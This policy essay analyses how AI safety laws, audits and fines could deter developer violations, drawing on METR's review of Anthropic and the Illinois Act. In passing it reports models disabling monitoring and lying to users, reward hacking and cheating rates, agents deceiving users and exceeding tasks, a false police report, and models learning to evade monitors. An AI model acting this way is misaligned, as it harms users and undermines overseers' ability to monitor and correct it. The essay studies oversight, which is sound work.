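Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could have explained the data as a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend.

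But readers couldn't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what caused the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, since a report about the danger of rapid progress shouldn't help people speed it up, but it doesn't explain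 why a government office or a second evaluator couldn't see the evidence in confidence.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", while its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

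The public sentence may have been literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2, and an auditor who had only that sentence couldn't have objected to it. Access to the unredacted version exposed the problem. Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act guarantee auditors unredacted copies of the documents that developers publish under them.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

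METR had both agreed and disagreed with Anthropic before, which makes it more believable than a reviewer that always does one or the other. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear.

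Anthropic agreed to all of this voluntarily and could have withdrawn. A mandate would remove that choice, but the Illinois law leaves out METR's right to tell the public when redactions had removed evidence its conclusions depended on. Under the Illinois law, the developer writes the explanation of what it has redacted, and the developer's confidentiality rules could stop the auditor from adding anything. Legislators could give every auditor the same right as METR in a sentence or two, without forcing any developer to reveal a secret.

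## Deciding when a finding is a punishable violation

An auditor's report might describe anything from a late document to a model that switched off its own monitoring. Legislators have to decide which findings can lead to a fine. The Illinois General Assembly covered three of the six obvious triggers:

| What the auditor finds | Can Illinois fine a large developer for it? |
|---|---|
| A required document or audit is missing | Yes |
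| The developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| The developer broke its own framework | Yes |
| A model misbehaved in a test | No |
| A model misbehaved in real use | No, but failing to report certain cases is a violation |
| Someone suffered harm | No, but failing to report certain cases is a violation |

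### What Illinois can punish

A missing document or audit is the easiest violation to prove. The document must also be "compliant", so publishing a framework that skips one of the ten required matters is a violation too. Large developers that don't file their yearly disclosure statement face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, which the state's emergency management agency can impose after a hearing, without going to court.

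False statements are harder to prove. Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Suppose a company covered by the Illinois law said the same when its private estimate was just under 2. The Attorney General would have to show that the statement was misleading, that the difference was material, and that the statement concerned catastrophic risk and not just productivity.

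A developer that breaches its own framework violates the Act even without bad intent and, on a literal reading, even if the breach is minor. The auditor reports only "material" deviations, but the penalty section doesn't use that word for framework breaches. If Larkspur promises to read 1 percent of its agent sessions and its staff read 0.99 percent, it has violated the Act. But the penalty depends on severity, and the Attorney General can decline to sue.

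The Act requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could hide an incident and face no penalty under that section. The section also doesn't cover retaliation against whistleblowers, which the Act bans elsewhere.

### When a developer has to report its own model

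Illinois treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable critical safety incident, not an offence. The deception counts as an incident only if the model was getting around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If the monitoring was OpenAI's own, disabling it seems to fit the definition. But the reported lie was to a user rather than to OpenAI, and the company would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI reasonably decided that it didn't, the company would not have to report the episode.

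The definition leaves out deception aimed only at users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both deception and overreach (knowingly going beyond the task). An Illinois developer could see many cases like these without having to report any.

The threshold for harm is also high. Short of a catastrophe, Illinois requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if someone dies or is injured. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July 2026. The loss-of-control category would cover such a case only if someone got hurt.

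### Measuring misbehaviour

Legislators could close these gaps by fining misaligned behaviour directly, but an enforcer would need an agreed way to measure it. Researchers have no agreed measure even for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as the OpenAI agent did when it copied a program.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. An agent that skipped a check nobody had explicitly required might be cheating by Thaman's definition but not by the institute's. The institute uses an AI model to spot cheating in the record of each run. That model may miss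 some cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

One recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security start-up that runs a public tracker of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its results for reward hacking across 25 scenarios, which ran from 0.8 percent to 62.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar test called CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports much higher rates from it:

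| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not reported | 39% |
| Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% (version not stated) |
| Gemini | 62.8% (version 3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not stated) |

Both tests rank Claude Opus 5.5 well ahead of Grok and Gemini, but they agree less on the rates, which a legal limit would depend on.

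### Where a legal limit could go

If a legislature set the limit at 5 percent, Opus 5.5 would pass on Gray Swan's test but score more than twice the limit on CheatBench. The statute would have to name a test, and that choice would matter as much as the number.

Results near the limit would also be uncertain. If a model cheats in 4.1 percent of n independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is about

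1.96 × √(0.041 × 0.959 / n).

With 1,000 runs, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 5 percent. Cutting the margin to 0.9 points would take about 1,900 runs. Repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios also aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty about how the model behaves in ordinary work is larger than the formula gives.

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan's target is a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. That is a sensible goal for engineers, but as a legal limit it would probably outlaw every model on the tracker. GPT-6.2 Astra would pass a limit of 1 percent, and both Claude models would fail it. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail a limit of 50 percent, but that limit would also allow a model to cheat 40 percent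 of the time.

A cheating rate doesn't account for how much people use a model. An agent that gets 100,000 chances to cheat in a day and takes 0.8 percent of them cheats 800 times. One that gets 1,000 chances and takes 62.8 percent cheats 628 times. If the state fined each act of cheating, the developer of the agent with the lower rate would pay more.

Developers would train their models to stay under whatever limit the law set, and some ways of doing this would be useless or harmful. A developer could train on the 25 published scenarios, so that the model learned to avoid cheating only in those. It could make the agent give up on hard tasks, because an agent can't cheat on a task it doesn't attempt. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A developer could include such an instruction during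 the test, but its customers might leave it out when they use the model.

The worst outcome would be a model that learned to hide its cheating. Mazeika warned that models may learn in training that evading their monitors is the most efficient way to earn a reward. If fines depended on how much cheating a monitor detected, developers who trained against that monitor could end up with models that cheated in ways it missed.

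Regulators could keep the scenarios secret, change them often and score useful work alongside cheating, but then a developer couldn't easily tell in advance whether its model was legal. Fines would also put pressure on the test's author, because every developer would want to help write the test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. There is no sign that Nvidia was treated leniently, and its open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking.

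The figures would be more useful for deciding when a developer must act. A law could require a developer to investigate, publish the result and explain its response if its model cheats in more than 5 percent of runs on a named test. The developer would be fined for failing to take those steps. A measurement error near the limit would then take up some staff time, and developers would have less reason to teach a model to hide its cheating.

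### Whose violation it is

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Axios uses this case to show how many parties might be responsible: the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customized and deployed the agent, and the user.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That is reasonable for damages, which a court can divide, but a fine for misaligned behaviour is harder to divide because the enforcer has to identify who broke the law. If a business retrains an open-weight model and the model starts cheating, the original developer may have no way of knowing.

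A finding is also harder to classify as a violation when the system was following instructions. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told Reuters that logs from recent incidents showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If he is right, an enforcer would have to ask who gave the instructions and whether anyone could have foreseen what the agent would do with them.

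A developer could still be responsible for other people's misuse. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. They want AI companies to keep a similar responsibility for misuse of their systems. This would work better for a model on the company's own servers, where the company can still change the safeguards, than for one that anyone can download.

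### Strict liability or fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm no matter how careful it was, while fault-based liability, such as negligence, applies only if the company failed to take reasonable care.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, argues that rules work best when they give full responsibility to the single party most able to prevent the harm, because that party then has to reduce the harm instead of building a paper record that clears it of blame. Under the proposal, whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions, regardless of fault. OpenAI would be treated as if it had itself hacked Hugging Face, and Google would be liable for the actions of another company's open model running on Google's hardware.

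Strict liability is most valuable when outsiders don't know what a company could have done. Suppose Larkspur could spend $2 million to redesign its training rewards, which would cut the expected harm from its agents by $5 million. If nobody outside the company knows the redesign is possible, a court applying a fault standard will probably not blame Larkspur for skipping it. Under strict liability, Larkspur pays for the harm, so the redesign saves it $3 million.

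The post goes further and proposes criminal liability, including judging whether the AI had criminal intent. One commenter replied that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim. This is a good objection to criminal liability, but it doesn't rule out civil liability.

The case for a fault standard is that some accidents happen despite every reasonable precaution, and strict liability makes companies pay for those too. That could discourage useful products whose benefits go mostly to other people. A fine also expresses blame, which makes little sense for a company that did everything it should have.

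Fault standards can also be demanding. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. AI companies therefore can't excuse weak testing by showing that their rivals' testing is just as weak. Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that US courts will impose strict liability, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, much as it has in computer security.

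Victims don't always have to explain what went wrong inside the model, because a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. It would be harder to infer fault from an agent's obscure decision halfway through a week of office work.

Strict liability seems better for compensating outsiders, at least where the company can pay. For fines, a fault standard or a specific duty is fairer and causes fewer problems when the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

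### The reward for not looking

Suppose Larkspur is considering a $100,000 test that has a 30 percent chance of revealing that its agents cheat. The auditor would read the results, and the fine for a cheating model is $1 million. If Larkspur doesn't run the test, there is a 5 percent chance that someone else will discover any cheating.

Running the test costs Larkspur $100,000 plus an expected fine of $300,000, for a total of $400,000. Not running it costs an expected $15,000 (30 percent of 5 percent of $1 million), so Larkspur can expect to save $385,000 by skipping the test.

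A bigger fine makes this worse. At $3 million, running the test costs an expected $1 million and not running it costs $45,000. More generally, if the test costs c, the chance that there is a problem is q, the chance that someone else finds it is p, and the fine is F, then not looking saves

c + q(1 − p)F,

which grows with F. A company might still run the test because it wants to fix the problem before customers or victims suffer, so the fine doesn't settle the matter alone. But it gives the company a reason to run fewer tests.

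Something like this happened in the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the oversight system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted even though procedures were formally correct.

Fault-based liability can also discourage testing. A commenter on the forum post noted that if a company tests a model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can use the test as proof of negligence. Strict liability for harm removes that reason to avoid testing, because the victim doesn't have to prove what the company knew. A strict fine on whatever the tests reveal gives the company a new reason to avoid them.

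Illinois avoids the worst of this because it doesn't fine developers for test results, but some of its duties still depend on what the developer knows. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring may never trigger it. A company that has never looked for cheating can also say in good faith that it knows of none. The Attorney General could, and probably should, argue that such a statement is unreasonable without any testing.

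### Duties to test and discounts for confessing

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory and fine the company for not testing. With a $1 million fine and a 60 percent chance that an auditor would notice, skipping the test would cost the company an expected $600,000, compared with $100,000 for running it, provided the company was not fined for the results.

But a company can run a test badly. Larkspur could meet its duty and learn almost nothing by using 25 easy scenarios, or a monitor that misses most of the cheating. Illinois doesn't prescribe any tests. A law could require developers to show that their tests find problems planted by someone else, which is harder to fake than a count of completed tests.

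Another approach is to reduce the fine when a company reports its own violation. The discount has to be large if the violation would probably have gone undiscovered. With a $1 million fine and a 10 percent chance of discovery, hiding a violation costs an expected $100,000, so reporting it saves money only if the reduced fine is below that. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 60 percent, any reduced fine below $600,000 is enough. Regular audits therefore let a state offer smaller discounts.

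A discount for self-reporting doesn't help with violations the developer never looked for, and a very generous one might make it cheap to break the rules and confess. The Illinois Act offers no discount. Its penalties depend on severity, and a court might impose a lower one on a developer that came forward, but the developer couldn't count on it. The Act also doesn't stop the Attorney General from using an incident report against the developer that sent it.

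### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Deadlines are simple to enforce because the state can compare the date of a report with the company's internal messages.

The developer still decides whether an event qualifies. Anthropic revealed the false homicide report only in October, about three months after it happened. A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, but Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to report some of them, according to Infobae.

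Even prompt reports would stay mostly private in Illinois. The Act exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2029 the state will publish anonymous, combined information about them annually. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to give details, but it also means other developers may not learn about a dangerous failure for a year unless officials or the company choose to tell them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

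### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company failed to test or decided not to report. Illinois bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

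A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who designs training rewards and happens to see a model cheating might not qualify. The disclosure must also go to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, a list that doesn't include the outside auditor.

The remedies are weak as well. The Act sets no fines for retaliation and creates no private right to sue, though it leaves the state's older Whistleblower Act in place. In California, by contrast, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

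### The dismissals at OpenAI

The missing protection for talking to auditors could matter in practice. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR.

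OpenAI gave a different account in an October 9 statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

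A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that person. The researchers deny the leak and say they had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

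Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The suspected leak reportedly concerned a feature of the Astra model that could make its processing harder to monitor. If so, the information was both a trade secret and a safety concern. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, but auditors also need to find out when a new design may defeat the monitoring they are checking.

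Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more careful about what they tell auditors. Wang said she worried that they would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from outside oversight. It hasn't pulled back entirely, since it announced later in October that METR and Redwood Research staff had worked inside the company in a pilot.

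Legislators could add the auditor to the list of people to whom employees may disclose problems, and require a secure channel that the company can't read. The auditor would still owe the company confidentiality, which would give its trade secrets some protection. Anthropic has tried part of this voluntarily. It gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, but excluded some categories, including model architectures. With clear written limits like these, employees know what they may say. But if a new design made monitoring harder, Anthropic's employees couldn't tell METR about it under these limits.

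### Enforcement without an AI law

The main federal enforcement effort relies on the FTC's much older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised safeguards that it knew didn't work, the agency wouldn't need an AI law to pursue it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that general ban, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

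The FTC's inquiry into AI companies began in the summer of 2026 and became public on September 30, when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating all three. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

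By November 4 the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. The investigation is not an accusation and may end without a case. Even so, Anthropic warned investors that it could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

Including METR creates a problem for auditing. Investigators have good reason to want an evaluator's notes, which may be the best independent evidence of what happened in an incident. But a company that expects the FTC to obtain those notes may tell the evaluator less. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which audit records an enforcer may demand and how it may use them.

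States are also using their general laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law on October 14. That case concerns harm to minors from ChatGPT, which the frontier-safety laws don't address.

The frontier-safety laws have hardly been tested. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so no one can have been penalized under it yet. California's SB 53 is in force, but Wilson Sonsini's July 2026 comparison doesn't mention any penalty under it.

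## Setting the size of the fine

There are no past cases to go by, so anyone judging the size of the penalties in these laws has to rely on theory, arithmetic and experience from other fields.

### The deterrence condition

In a 1968 paper, the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh what they would gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from the same idea in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* when they design rewards for training AI models.

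Let g be what a company gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that an authority detects and punishes the violation, and F the fine. A company that breaks the rule can expect to end up with g − pF, compared with zero if it complies. The violation doesn't pay when

pF ≥ g, or F ≥ g / p.

A fine equal to the gain is enough only if punishment is certain. If the chance of punishment is one half, the fine must be at least twice the gain, and if the chance is 10 percent, it must be at least ten times the gain.

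The gain here is how much more the company gets by cheating than it could get honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) reaches the same condition in a model of people who can either improve their qualifications or fake them, for example on a loan application. When improving is nearly as easy as faking, a small penalty is enough to deter faking. A government can therefore also deter violations by making compliance cheaper, perhaps by publishing a good safety test that every developer can use.

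Economists who followed Becker often tie the fine to the harm instead of the gain. If a violation does harm h and is punished with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the company pay for that harm on average, and a company that gains more than h will break the rule and pay. This makes sense for parking fines, because a few people have good reasons to park illegally. It makes less sense when legislators have already decided that nobody should release a model without a certain safeguard, and the minimum fine should then be based on the company's gain.

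### Why some violations continue

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but inspectors respond to incentives too. Economists call this an inspection game.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gains $10 million by skipping a safeguard and pays a $40 million fine if the auditor looks closely. A close look costs the auditor $1 million. Catching a violation is worth $5 million to her, perhaps because the government rewards her for it.

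If the developer always complied, she would spend $1 million each time and find nothing, so she would stop looking. The developer could then skip the safeguard safely. That would make a close look worthwhile again, and the developer would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is one in which both are unpredictable:

- The auditor looks closely 25 percent of the time (10/40), which makes the developer's expected fine equal to its gain.
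- The developer violates 20 percent of the time (1/5), which makes the auditor's expected reward equal to her cost.

Doubling the fine to $80 million doesn't change how often the developer violates, which stays at 20 percent of the time. The auditor just needs to look closely half as often to deter the developer as much as before, so her rate falls to 12.5 percent. To reduce violations, the government has to make audits cheaper or reward the auditor more for catching violations. If a close look cost $500,000, the violation rate would fall to 10 percent, and it would reach zero only if a close look cost nothing.

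In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the auditor also pays a penalty for investigating someone who complied. A penalty of $1 million would raise the violation rate in this example to a third, because the auditor would be more reluctant to investigate. Their players are two AI models, one that answers questions and one that checks the answers, so their work explains the logic but doesn't show how companies behave. They also find that the players don't necessarily settle at the equilibrium. Something similar may happen in business regulation, where scrutiny often rises after a scandal and fades in quiet years.

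A government can do better by committing in advance. If it promised a 26 percent chance of a close audit, and kept its promise even when auditors found nothing, the developer in the example would always do better by complying. A yearly audit mandate is partly such a commitment, because no official has to decide each year whether an audit is worth the money. But Illinois doesn't specify how closely the auditor must look, and the Attorney General can still decide not to sue, so the mandate doesn't determine p.

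In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the authority commits to its audit policy, yet the best uniform rate of checking still leaves some cheating. People differ in how much they would lose if caught, and deterring the last few costs more than it is worth, so an audit system that finds a violation every year hasn't necessarily failed.

### What the laws allow

American legislators have mostly chosen fixed sums, while the EU has chosen shares of a company's worldwide revenue. The table gives the maximum penalties.

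| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What makes the maximum grow |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Repeat violations |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | $1 million per violation per day | Time |
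| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Time |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending in Congress) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Time |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30 percent for later violations | The cost of training |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Revenue |
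| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Revenue |

Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois copied its structure from the RAISE Act. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law cut both by 90 percent. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul seems to have doubts about his state's figures. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that he said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning.

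SB 1047 would instead have set the maximum fine as a percentage of the cost of training at average cloud-computing prices. The fine applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for any later one. Even a start-up without revenue would therefore have faced a substantial penalty. But training costs are a poor guide to what a company gains from a violation, and the maximum fine would fall as better algorithms reduced the computing that a given model needs.

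The FRONTIER Act text in the U.S. House of Representatives counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could sue and ask the court to order compliance as well as payment. The bill's reporting and disclosure penalties apply to every frontier developer, not only to large ones as in the Illinois law.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, after which the Secretary could issue a renewable final order for 90 days. Besides the penalty of $10 million a day, anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with daily penalties twice as high,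 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The EU's enforcement powers

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and it entrusts the work to its AI Office. The Commission counts the turnover of the whole corporate group, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains, so a company can't reduce its fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. National authorities enforce most other parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the separate fines for those parts, including up to 1 percent of turnover for giving authorities misleading information.

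The duties of model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
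- require the provider to correct a violation or reduce a risk
- impose fines

The Commission's access to a model can extend to its source code, and the corrective measures can include withdrawing the model from the EU market. These powers go further than those of the Illinois Attorney General, who normally receives a redacted audit report and has to sue to collect a penalty. The Commission can examine the model directly and then impose the fine itself, though the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

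The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official guide to this part of the Act, says that a fine requires fault, meaning an intentional or negligent violation. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect information, ignoring a request for corrective measures or refusing access to its model. A provider that expected a bad evaluation would gain little by keeping the evaluators out, since the maximum fine would be the same either way.

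The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, changed who supervises products built on these models. When the same company or group develops both the model and the AI system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. One example is a chatbot built by the company that trained the underlying model. The original Act already let the AI Office monitor such systems, but national authorities also had a role. The change took effect on August 2, along with new enforcement tools for the AI Office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

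The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the EU was still negotiating the package, explains that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. The article's greater concern was staffing. A large maximum fine does little if the office can investigate only a few cases, and the article cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

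### A 30-day head start

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue has a new model ready but needs another 30 days to finish a safeguard that the law requires. Releasing the model immediately would earn the developer $500 million in extra profit, with a 50% chance of punishment.

The fine must therefore be at least $1 billion. The next table shows the maximum fine under each law or bill if the missing safeguard counted as a single first violation.

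| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| SB 1047, if training cost $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Yes |

The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which the developer earns in about ten and a half minutes. Even if punishment were certain, that fine would take away only 0.2 percent of the gain. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would take away more, but still far too little.

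An enforcer might find several violations in one skipped safeguard, because the developer could also have published a misleading report and broken several promises in its framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, 34 separate violations lasting 30 days each would bring the maximum fine to just over $1 billion. Reaching $1 billion in Illinois would take 334 violations. A court might accept a handful of separate violations, but probably not dozens from one decision.

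The chance of punishment makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million | 1.1% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 2% |
| 33% | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $10 billion | 20% |

The EU's 3 percent fine deters violations only if the chance of punishment is at least one in three. If the chance is 10 percent, even the 7 percent fine for banned uses is too small. An audit that raised the chance of punishment from 10 to 50 percent would reduce the fine needed by $4 billion.

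These calculations assume that the developer cares only about expected profit and knows the odds. They also assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine, that the developer can pay it and does so immediately, that nobody takes the extra profit away, and that being caught does no other damage to the business.

Dropping some of these assumptions makes deterrence harder. Large cases take years, and a fine paid later costs a company less in today's money. If the fine comes four years after the violation and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the fine has to be $1.46 billion instead of $1 billion. The EU maximum only just covers that, and the Commission may fine less because it has to keep a fine proportionate to the violation. If the developer expected a fine of 1 percent of turnover, or $500 million, the expected cost would be $250 million and the early release would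 be profitable.

The gain may also be much larger than $500 million. If an early lead raised the market value of a trillion-dollar company by 1 percent, its shareholders would gain $10 billion. At even odds, the fine would have to be $20 billion, or 40 percent of the developer's yearly revenue. None of the laws in the table allows a fine near that size. A company may also be unable to pay that much.

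But a court can sometimes take away the extra profit as well as impose a fine, and California is asking for something similar in its suit against OpenAI. If the court took the $500 million in extra profit, another $500 million in fines would be enough at even odds. The total payment would still be $1 billion, but only half of it would be subject to a statutory maximum.

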